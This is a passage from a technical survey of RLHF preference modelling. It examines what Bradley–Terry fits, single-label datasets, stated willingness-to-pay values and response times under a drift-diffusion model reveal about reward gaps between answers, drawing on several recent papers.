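Differences in attention can also reverse the fitted order. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the defaults are all zero, and raters compare each pair equally often. B and C might be almost identical except for one mistake in C, which makes them easy to compare, while A is written in a different style. Arena's voters also found similar models easier to compare. The table uses one version of Xing's numbers.

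| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Better answer's win rate | Win rate under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 63% |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 65% |

The majority is right on every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly rank B first. Suppose there are 100 labels per pair. A wins 55 times against each rival, or 110 times in all. B wins 45 times against A and 73 times against C, where its advantage was easy to see, or 118 times in all. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so when all pairs have equally many labels, the answer with more wins gets the higher score.

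Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only increase confidence in the wrong order. The sign estimator was designed to handle differences between people, but it would also get the order right here, because A, B, C agrees with more labels than any other order. It would not recover the gaps, and it would fail if a default were strong enough to make the majority label wrong.

A more flexible model can't solve the problem from the labels alone. Xing proves that if the defaults can take any values, every set of rewards fits the win rates exactly. For example, an analyst can assign A, B and C rewards of 0, 50 and 7, then choose defaults that produce the observed log odds.

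Setting all the defaults to zero restores the order but not the gaps. The analyst can choose any rewards that agree with the majorities and then set

attention = log odds / reward gap

for each pair. In the example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the labels as well as 2, 1 and 0 do. Attention between A and B simply falls from 0.2 to about 0.002. Labels determine only the product of attention and gap, so if attention can differ freely between pairs, noisy labels provide the same ordinal information as errorless ones. The inference from error rates to reward gaps therefore depends on a restriction on attention, such as a common value for all pairs.

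### Even splits with no information

An analyst who looks for pairs that split raters evenly may find near ties, where Bradley–Terry labels locate a gap most precisely, or pairs for which attention and the default are both zero. In the second case, each label is a fair coin toss, with a full bit of entropy, or uncertainty, but no information about the reward.

Suppose the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the default is zero. A label then provides 0.16 bits about which answer is better when attention is 1, but only 0.0018 bits when attention is 0.1, although the label's entropy is one bit in both cases. When attention is low, the information is roughly proportional to its square, so raters who are half as attentive must provide about four times as many labels to give the same information.

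As Xing points out, choosing comparisons more cleverly doesn't help if it leaves attention unchanged. It may make things worse, since an algorithm that looks for pairs on which raters split evenly will keep returning to pairs that nobody is examining. The evidence that attention varies in this way is still indirect. The cycles in Arena's votes fit the model but have other possible causes. The experiment with tilted bars found large differences between people, but on a perceptual task.

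An even split can also come from a rater who notices every difference and is torn between the options. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) discuss the choice between a faster drive and a safer one. Under their model, a rater who sees an advantage of 5 in speed and a disadvantage of 5 in safety will probably call the two drives incomparable, if that answer is allowed. If she has to pick one, she picks each half the time, just as she would if the drives were identical.

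### Preferences made up on the spot

All these models assume that raters have a preference before anyone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion to report. In other cases, people have relevant values but form a preference from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer.

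Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such behavior in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate AI answers, they found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of the cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected a preference constructed on the spot. In one case of a constructed preference, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

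In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and in 281 cases one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of those cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

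These errors didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency. Part of this bias may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

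The evidence bears only indirectly on comparison labels. Someone who gives the same greeting a score of 50 one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer the greeting to an insult every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

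They also accept that inconsistency can be informative. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it may be reasonable to infer that she weakly prefers A and to train on that. But the same percentage could come from the order of the answers or from a word that caught her eye. In Xing's terms, these effects belong in the default, and a person with no opinion has no gap for attention to act on.

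Repeating a question can reveal whether a rater's answers are stable, but not whether raters understand the question the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both may answer consistently. Fitting a separate reward function for each person would then be the wrong solution, because the disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions.

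### When inconsistency helps

If all raters have the same reward function, attention is the same for every pair, and there are no default answers, the Bradley–Terry fit can still recover the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards, however noisy the comparisons are.

Richer models can relax some of these conditions, for instance by giving each rater a separate noise scale or adding a term for the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but object that varying the amount of noise is not enough, because a rater with no preference and one who responds to wording need different treatment.

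Systematic errors can be useful too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and used an algorithm to infer their rewards from their behavior. They gave the algorithm an exact model of how each simulated person made decisions. In 20 small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at a suitable strength, made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

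One of the eight was Boltzmann noise, which is equivalent to Bradley–Terry errors. Chan and colleagues prove that in some choices between two actions, a perfectly rational person's behavior gives no information about which of many possible rewards is correct, while the choice probabilities of a person with Boltzmann noise identify it exactly. The same effect occurs when a single pair is judged many times.

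Shortsightedness helped for a different reason. In a driving simulation, an algorithm had to identify a driver's reward function from four possibilities, which takes two bits. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four, so their behavior provided less than 0.01 bits. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot, so their behavior provided about one bit.

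These benefits depend on knowing how the person is irrational. When the algorithm assumed Boltzmann noise but the simulated person had some other bias, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often still better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Real people have several biases at once, so even the kind is uncertain for real raters.

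A systematic bias can make comparison labels more informative, as Chan and colleagues found for actions. Suppose a rater makes no random errors but always adds a 3-point bonus to whichever answer she sees first. If A is better than B by 2 points, she chooses whichever of the two comes first. If C is better than D by 5, she chooses C in either order. An analyst who knows the size of the bonus and shows her each pair in both orders learns that the first gap is less than 3 and the second is more than 3. Labels from an unbiased rater who made no errors could not reveal this. An analyst who knows only that the bonus is the same for both pairs still learns that the second gap is larger. If the bonus can differ from pair to pair, as Xing's defaults can, the analyst can't tell which gap is larger.

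## Language-model training data with one label per pair

In datasets used to train reward models, people rarely compare the same two answers more than once, so the size of the reward gap between them can't be inferred from how often people choose one over the other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, which at the time had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical training set, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers have N/2 labels.

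A single label fits any positive reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that pair alone drives the gap to infinity, because a larger gap always makes the recorded label more probable. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) concludes that one label can't reveal how often people would choose an answer if asked repeatedly. This is true of each pair in isolation, but a reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of other answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that standard training relies entirely on this generalization to learn how strong a preference is.

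### Learning gaps from different pairs

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, each with a different prompt. In every pair, the two answers are equally good except that one includes an invented citation, and raters choose the other answer in 900 pairs. If the reward model represents invented citations the same way in every pair and gives them a single weight, the best-fitting weight is ln(900/100), or 2.2 noise units, with a standard error of 0.1. An analyst would get the same estimate with the same precision from 1,000 independent labels on one pair.

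Now suppose that in another 1,000 pairs, the two answers differ only in that one ignores the requested format, and raters choose the other in 750. That flaw lowers the reward by 1.1 units, so the invented citation is twice as bad. We can learn this from the labels even though nobody judged any pair twice.

This calculation assumes the flaw has the same effect in every pair. The 900 choices could also come from 800 pairs in which everyone would reject the invented citation and 200 in which nobody notices it and people choose at random. The estimate of 2.2 is then wrong for both groups. If the first group consists of medical questions, a reward model that represents the topic can learn separate weights for the two groups. If the groups differ in something the model doesn't represent, single labels can't reveal the difference, but repeated labels on the same pairs would.

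A reward model that can tell every pair apart can instead fit each label separately, and the reward gap in every pair then grows without limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and adds a penalty that prevents it. Developers can also limit the problem by training on each label only once, as Anthropic typically did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). With either method, the size of the learned gaps depends partly on the training procedure.

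Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn reward gaps from pairs that are each labeled only once. The proof requires the network to score answers from a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and the answer, and the true reward to vary smoothly with those numbers. The error in most gaps then shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow for long embeddings. With 12 numbers and values of 2 and 1 for the theorem's smoothness and regularity constants, halving the error bound takes about 256 times as many labels. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the theorem doesn't explain why reward models work with the datasets developers have.

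The bound on a gap's error is also about 36 times larger at a win rate of 99% than at 50%, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. But answers can also be too close. In their experiments, reward models trained on two answers of similar quality per prompt were often uninformative, and comparing answers to different prompts helped considerably. Other reward models supplied the labels in these experiments, and it is less clear that a person could judge between answers to different prompts, such as a poem and a proof.

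The guarantee assumes that the logistic curve is correct. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the link function can be unknown if it is the same for all pairs. Suppose two reward functions, each with its own link function, reproduce all the win rates. The gaps under one must then be a rising function m of the gaps under the other. Gaps add up, so if three answers to one prompt are separated by gaps of u and v, then

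m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If such triples cover gaps of every size, m can only multiply every gap by the same constant, so the two reward functions have the same ratios between gaps. One label per prompt is enough, as long as the sampling procedure could have selected any of the three pairs. This extends Debreu's argument to unrepeated comparisons, but it still assumes that the noise doesn't vary from pair to pair.

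Developers can check the learned gaps in score by sorting held-out pairs by predicted gap and counting how often raters chose the higher-scoring answer. If the predicted gap is 2, raters should choose that answer 88% of the time. Anthropic's reward model for helpfulness was very well calibrated on this test, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Anthropic's reward models became less well calibrated at high scores, and training moves the language model toward answers with high scores. The test also checks only averages, so a group of pairs with an average win rate of 88% may contain some with 76% and others with 100%. *CHARM* (2025) grouped answers by the language model that wrote them, and found that reward models overvalued some language models relative to their Chatbot Arena scores.

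### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two answers as the true reward does. This is enough for picking the best of several answers to one prompt. They tested reward models on this task in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, picking the best of 500 answers each time. They compared Bradley–Terry training with an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison. The classifier generally picked better answers, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels were simulated, and the runs didn't test uses that depend on how much better one answer is than another.

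Knowing the order of answers from worst to best can also be enough when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who wants to maximize the new model's win rate against the original one, minus this penalty. The best reward for an answer is the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, with ties counting half. If the original model is equally likely to give three answers worth 0, 1 and 10, their new rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Answers worth 0, 9 and 10 get the same new rewards, so the developer only has to learn the order.

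The size of the gaps doesn't matter here because the developer chose win rate as the goal, and win rate counts every win equally, whether the better response corrects a comma or a drug dose.

### When the size of a gap matters

Most developers instead maximize the average reward itself, minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the original. The optimal model's odds of giving one answer rather than another are the original model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, this factor is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. When 75% of raters prefer the first answer, their odds are three to one, so the model's odds triple if β is 1 and rise ninefold if β is 0.5.

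*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two very good answers, one that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, Bradley–Terry rewards multiply the odds of giving the second answer instead of the first by 10. Thurstone's curve, after the usual conversion, would give a factor of 3.7. The paper proposes using the logarithm of the win rate against the reference as the reward, which gives a factor of only 1.01. All three rewards rank the answers the same way.

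They prefer the last one because people would see little difference between the two answers if the reference is already good, and because a reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. Their formula follows from the goal of producing answers that people would prefer to the reference, and the labels don't determine whether that is the right goal.

The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter more than the unit of reward. Kallus considers a developer who limits how far training can move the model, instead of choosing β. Doubling every reward then doesn't affect the result, but doubling only some of the gaps does.

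The gaps between scores also affect how quickly a language model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking can train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model usually produces. Their lower limit on training time grows tenfold when the variance of those scores falls by a factor of 1,000. In some of their experiments, a learned reward with more variance worked better than the true reward, so the correct gaps are not always the ones that make training fastest.

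Averaging over prompts raises a different problem because training changes one network that answers all of them, and a change that improves some answers may make others worse. A developer who picks the best of ten drafts avoids this by choosing separately for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. They followed 100 held-out pairs during training. The average penalty fell, but the penalty for 27% of the pairs ended higher than it started.

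### A theorem about order alone

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which answers are better can always select the model a developer would prefer. Suppose there are only two models, and they differ on only two prompts. Two developers agree that Model 1 answers the first prompt better and Model 2 answers the second better, so they give the same labels. One developer values the improvement on the first prompt at 5 and on the second at 1, so she prefers Model 1. The other values them at 1 and 5, so he prefers Model 2.

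The two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets, however many pairs they label. The algorithm must then select the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. The problem doesn't depend on disagreement among raters, because each dataset reflects a single developer's preferences.

The labels leave the reward for each prompt undetermined up to an added constant, but this doesn't affect how models are ranked. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions rank all models the same way if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. The developer therefore needs to measure reward differences between responses to the same prompt on a scale shared across prompts, but doesn't need to know whether a good poem for one prompt is better than a good proof for another.

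The theorem assumes that labels are deterministic. If the developers made Bradley–Terry errors with a noise scale of 1, the first would choose the better answer 99.3% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second, while the other developer would choose it 73% of the time on the first and 99.3% on the second. Their datasets would differ, and with enough labels, one could tell which model each developer prefers. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the Bradley–Terry model, and Whitfill and Slocum make a separate case against it.

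The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer who makes no errors could find the better model in the example with one label by comparing the two models as a whole, but this is impractical when models differ on millions of prompts. An algorithm that can't succeed in every case may also still succeed in many. For example, if one available model is better than the others on every prompt, the order of the answers to each prompt is enough to identify it.

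### Spelling errors and medical errors

Whitfill and Slocum's main example against Bradley–Terry uses two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. They argue that people would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important.

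If the choice frequencies really are that high, the objection is sound. In a related illustration, fixing a medical error is worth 100 and each of two minor improvements is worth 0.2. With a noise scale of 1, a gap of 0.2 would produce a win rate of only 55%. A win rate of 99.9% would require a noise scale of about 0.03 for that pair. The example therefore violates the assumption that all pairs share one noise scale. It works because a spelling error, like the difference between five cents and six, can be trivial but impossible to miss.

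Real raters may not behave as the example supposes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, with deliberate flaws in some of the answers. They then collected 5,280 comparisons from crowd workers and 200 from "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The paper reports Elo ratings, which the table converts into win rates and gaps in noise units.

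| Flaw | Crowd workers choosing the correct answer | Gap | Experts choosing the correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 57% | 0.29 | 53% | 0.14 |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 0.38 | 83% | 1.55 |
| Half the length, no errors | 67% | 0.70 | 68% | 0.77 |

None of these win rates is near 100%. Crowd workers penalized major factual errors only slightly more than spelling errors, and less than brevity. The experts' gap for factual errors is 11 times their gap for spelling errors, but this ratio is very imprecise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

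For the crowd workers, Bradley–Terry gives spelling and factual errors similar importance, as Whitfill and Slocum predicted, but for a different reason. Wu and Aji conclude that these raters generally didn't check facts unless an error was glaring. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators rewarded dense answers with many references, and that this density hid factual errors. Asking raters how much better an answer is wouldn't solve this, because someone who doesn't notice a medical error will see no value in fixing it.

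### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money gives different prompts a common unit, so an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1. They prove that if the stated values are accurate and cover every pair of answers, training on them selects the preferred model. The result also assumes a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent.

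Five hired labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They said each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Nobody paid the amounts they stated. Some judgments used another scale, on which a reference improvement was worth 1. In one example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only "#NAME?", and the value of the better one was 6.34. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, and the value was 0.13.

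Only one labeler judged each item in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's values by the standard deviation of those values to put everyone on the same scale. They justify this by noting that multiplying a reward function by a constant doesn't change which model is preferred, but that is true only if the constant is the same for all prompts. Using a different constant for each person changes the relative weight of the prompts each person judged, unless all five labelers care equally strongly overall.

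To check the quality of the values, they trained one model on the choices with ordinary DPO and another on the stated values with CDPO, a modified version that minimizes the squared error between predicted gaps and stated values. The CDPO model's mean squared error on held-out values was 56% lower.

This isn't a fair test of which method learns more about preferences, because only one model was trained to predict the kind of value used for scoring. Training on squared error also moves a model's predictions closer to the mean when it is uncertain. Suppose both models' gaps have a correlation of 0.3 with the stated values, and the values have mean 0 and variance 1. If the first model's gaps are as spread out as the values, its squared error is 2(1 − 0.3) = 1.4. A model that shrinks its predictions optimally has an error of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, which is 35% lower, although it has learned nothing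 more. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, which is also lower than 1.4.

Whitfill and Slocum scaled the values to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry gaps. If the spreads also matched exactly on the held-out pairs, shrinkage could explain at most a 50% reduction, and the rest of the 56% reduction would suggest that the values contain more information. But with a correlation of 0.3, shrinkage would explain the whole reduction if the first model's gaps were 37% more spread out than the values. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem, the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model has learned nothing about size, and changing the unit does not affect it.

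The Bradley–Terry model does not imply a logistic distribution of values across the dataset, although Whitfill and Slocum argue that it does and report that the values they collected are more peaked and have thinner tails. In the assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out, the logistic distribution describes the difference between a rater's errors on two answers, not the differences in true reward across pairs. A dataset in which every gap in true reward is 1 and a dataset with gaps from 0 to 10 can both follow Bradley–Terry exactly. To test the error distribution with stated values, researchers would need many judgments of the same pair and would have to assume that people state their momentary impressions.

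### Results after training

The best evidence for the stated values comes from an experiment in which labelers also chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, labelers said which answer was better and how much the improvement was worth, and then which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, DPO in effect favors the model that wins more of them, while CDPO favors the one with the larger total value.

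CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was correct in 92% and DPO in 33%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods count as correct when the labeler is indifferent. This test is fairer because neither method was trained on the choice between models. The difference is statistically clear, but the labelers judged the models by the same prompts they had just valued. The researchers also chose this design after it looked promising in a pilot.

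In another experiment, which used a reward model to simulate the labels, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. CDPO received the exact reward gap for each pair, while DPO received only the gap's sign. The comparison shows how useful accurate gaps would be, but DPO's labels contained none of the errors that the Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate the size of a gap.

The last experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the real judgments.

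| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

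CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as its designers intended. But both methods were close to chance on the unweighted measure, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these results. The gain on Arena-Hard is 55% in relative terms but only about 2 percentage points.

The results also depend heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of the table's 0.1, CDPO favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both did so 34% of the time. The two methods performed almost equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

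## Response times, graded answers and fixed thresholds

Gabriela Tavares and her colleagues had people judge which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and also recorded how long each choice took. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when their distances from it differed most. Xing calculates that one response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of that difference, 350 times as much as one label.

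Labels reveal the size of a gap only through how often they agree, so estimating it requires many labels on the same pair. On the curve Xing fitted to all the choices, ten labels on one pair would all agree 6% of the time at a gap of one step and 72% of the time at a gap of three steps.

Even at 0.035 bits per response time, an analyst who had only the times would need at least 57 of them to identify one of four equally likely gap sizes, which takes two bits. People also differed in how well they saw the bars. The slopes of their individual curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step, so at a gap of one step the least sensitive person would pick the closer bar 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. An analyst who assumed that both were equally noisy would conclude that the same gap was six times as large for one as for the other.

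Where people looked also predicted what they chose. Each extra second looking at one bar instead of the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a real one-step difference. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it. He also notes that the task was perceptual. Every question had a correct answer, and nobody had to decide what they valued.

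### Why close decisions take longer

Psychologists usually explain response times with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, the person keeps a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. The tally drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap Δ, while random fluctuations push it both ways. The person chooses when the tally reaches a barrier, at +a for the first option or −a for the second. A large gap makes the tally drift quickly to a barrier, but in a near-tie it moves mostly by random fluctuation and can take a long time to reach one.

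Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from this:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ))

mean decision time = a tanh(aΔ) / Δ, or a² for an exact tie.

The probability is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1/(2a). A cautious person has a high barrier and therefore makes fewer errors but takes longer. If we count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(aΔ), so

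Δ = a × (average choice) / (mean decision time).

Suppose a is 1 and a rater always picks the first option, taking 0.2 time units on average. The gap estimated from the labels alone is infinite, while the formula gives 5, or 10 noise units.

For this process, a choice and its response time together carry Fisher information of tanh(x/2)/(2x) about a gap of x noise units, while the choice alone carries p(1−p). For large gaps, the information falls like 1/x with the response time and like e⁻ˣ without it. The last column of the table assumes that the analyst knows the barrier.

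| Gap in noise units | Mean decision time, as a share of a tie's | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Timed labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 510 | 430 |
| 3 | 60% | 2,200 | 660 |
| 6 | 33% | 40,500 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Response times add a great deal of information when the labels are unanimous, but little near a tie, where the labels are already informative. Sawarni and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. When a model is fit to labels alone, its error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The error grows far more slowly when the fit also uses response times.

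The model fits the tilted bars reasonably well. With the pooled slope, it predicts that decisions at the largest gap take 55% as long as ties, and the recorded ratio was 64%. But people also need time to see the bars and press a key, and 0.4 seconds for that would account for the difference. (One adjustable number fitted to one ratio is not much of a test.)

This extra time is a much bigger problem for text than for images. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on what people have to read. Suppose a rater who has read both essays takes two seconds to decide when they are tied. A gap of 10 noise units then takes 0.4 seconds. Reading two essays can take minutes, but if the analyst overestimates that time by only 0.2 seconds, she halves the remaining time and doubles her estimate of the gap.

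When each pair has only one label, the analyst has no mean response time for it and has to predict one from other pairs. Errors in that prediction would carry over into the reward estimate. Sawarni and colleagues reduce their effect with a loss that starts from a rough reward estimate, fitted to the labels, and corrects it using each recorded time. If the rough estimate and the predicted time are both 20% too high, dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives a reward gap that is 17% too low, while the corrected gap is 3% too high. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images, this loss did better than using labels alone.

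*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to help a model infer an unfamiliar rater's reward function from examples in its prompt. It proves that labels alone aren't enough to do this for every reward function, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The method assumes that several raters share each reward function.

Xing suggests that response times could also separate a true near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to notice. Under the drift-diffusion model, this works if the raters were hasty, but not if the difference was hard to detect. A careful rater with a barrier of 1 and a gap of 0.05 picks the better answer 52.5% of the time, and so does a hasty rater with a barrier of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5. The hasty rater takes a hundredth as long, so the times show that the hasty rater's split isn't a tie. But if a careful rater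 compares two programs with a gap of 5, and the security hole in one is so obscure that evidence about it builds up at a hundredth of the normal speed, the choices and times are exactly the same as for the careful rater with the gap of 0.05.

### Raters who work at different speeds

Response times can also help when raters have different preferences. In an earlier example, 70% of people prefer an option by one noise unit and 30% prefer the alternative by five, so the average preference is 0.8 units against the option, yet 51.4% of labels favor it. If everyone has the same barrier, the objectors take 39% as long to decide as an indifferent rater would, and the supporters take 92% as long. Quick answers therefore come disproportionately from the people with the strongest preferences.

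In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the average preference from only one choice per anonymous person. They multiply each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, and average the results. If the barrier is 1, so that ties take one time unit on average, a choice made after 0.2 units has a weight of 4.0, one made after 0.5 units has 1.0, and one made after 1 unit has 0.16. They prove that these are the only smooth weights that give the right average for every possible mix of preferences. In the example, about 200 people would be enough to show with 99% reliability that the average is against the option. Without response times, even unlimited labels would give the wrong answer.

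The weights depend on the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from how often people decide very quickly. The estimate converges slowly. With one of their recommended settings, the systematic error shrinks by less than half when the number of people grows from 10,000 to a million. They tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between a sum of money now and a larger one later. The method did as well as a version that knew the barrier, while the error of a fit to labels alone stopped shrinking.

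The main assumption is that everyone has the same barrier. Someone who does everything quickly therefore appears to have strong preferences and gets more influence. Careless clicks are worse, because a random click after 0.05 time units has a weight of 19, as much as 19 choices made after half a unit combined.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards of the two options when the rater chose faster. Only the order of each rater's times matters, so doubling all of one rater's times would not change the result.

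For example, suppose a rater made one choice in 5 seconds and another in 10. To score a reward model, ResponseRank adds an imaginary pair with a gap of zero in last place and computes the probability of the whole ranking. With a gap of 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, this probability is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49.

If we swap the two gaps, it falls to 0.22. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.64 either way, because it doesn't depend on which choice was faster. If a rater made only one choice, the two methods are identical.

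Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and response times, with speeds that varied between groups of comparisons. It matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data and recovered the relative sizes of the gaps better. A rival method that fitted the times to a formula, without allowing for differences in speed, did worse than Bradley–Terry.

MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language-model answers, has four labels on each comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, along with their real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by rater and by text length, but the times still didn't improve the reward model. They suspect that the recorded times included the time raters spent filling in how strong their preference was and why. Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard datasets for language models don't record response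 times, so there is little else to test on.

ResponseRank worked better when it ranked comparisons by how far the four raters agreed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and the method matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But unlike response times, which are a by-product of labeling, agreement requires several labels on every pair, and those labels could have gone to new pairs instead. On MultiPref's own test data, even random rankings beat Bradley–Terry, apparently by reducing overfitting, so some of the benefit there was unrelated to preference strength. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2.

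### Fixed thresholds

A rater can also judge one answer against a fixed standard, for instance whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use two such questions, which they call anchors, to train a reward model that predicts the mean and spread of people's judgments of each answer.

Their model is Thurstone's, with a separate spread for each answer and no correlation. If answer A has mean 2 and spread 2, and answer B has mean 1 and spread 1, then

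P(A beats B) = Φ( (2 − 1) / √(2² + 1²) ) = 67%.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons still leave the zero and the unit undetermined, so multiplying both means and both spreads by ten keeps the win rate at 67%. With only two answers to a prompt, the problem is worse, because one win rate has to determine two means and two spreads. (With five answers, there are ten win rates for ten unknowns, two of which only set the zero and the unit, so comparisons could in principle determine the rest.)

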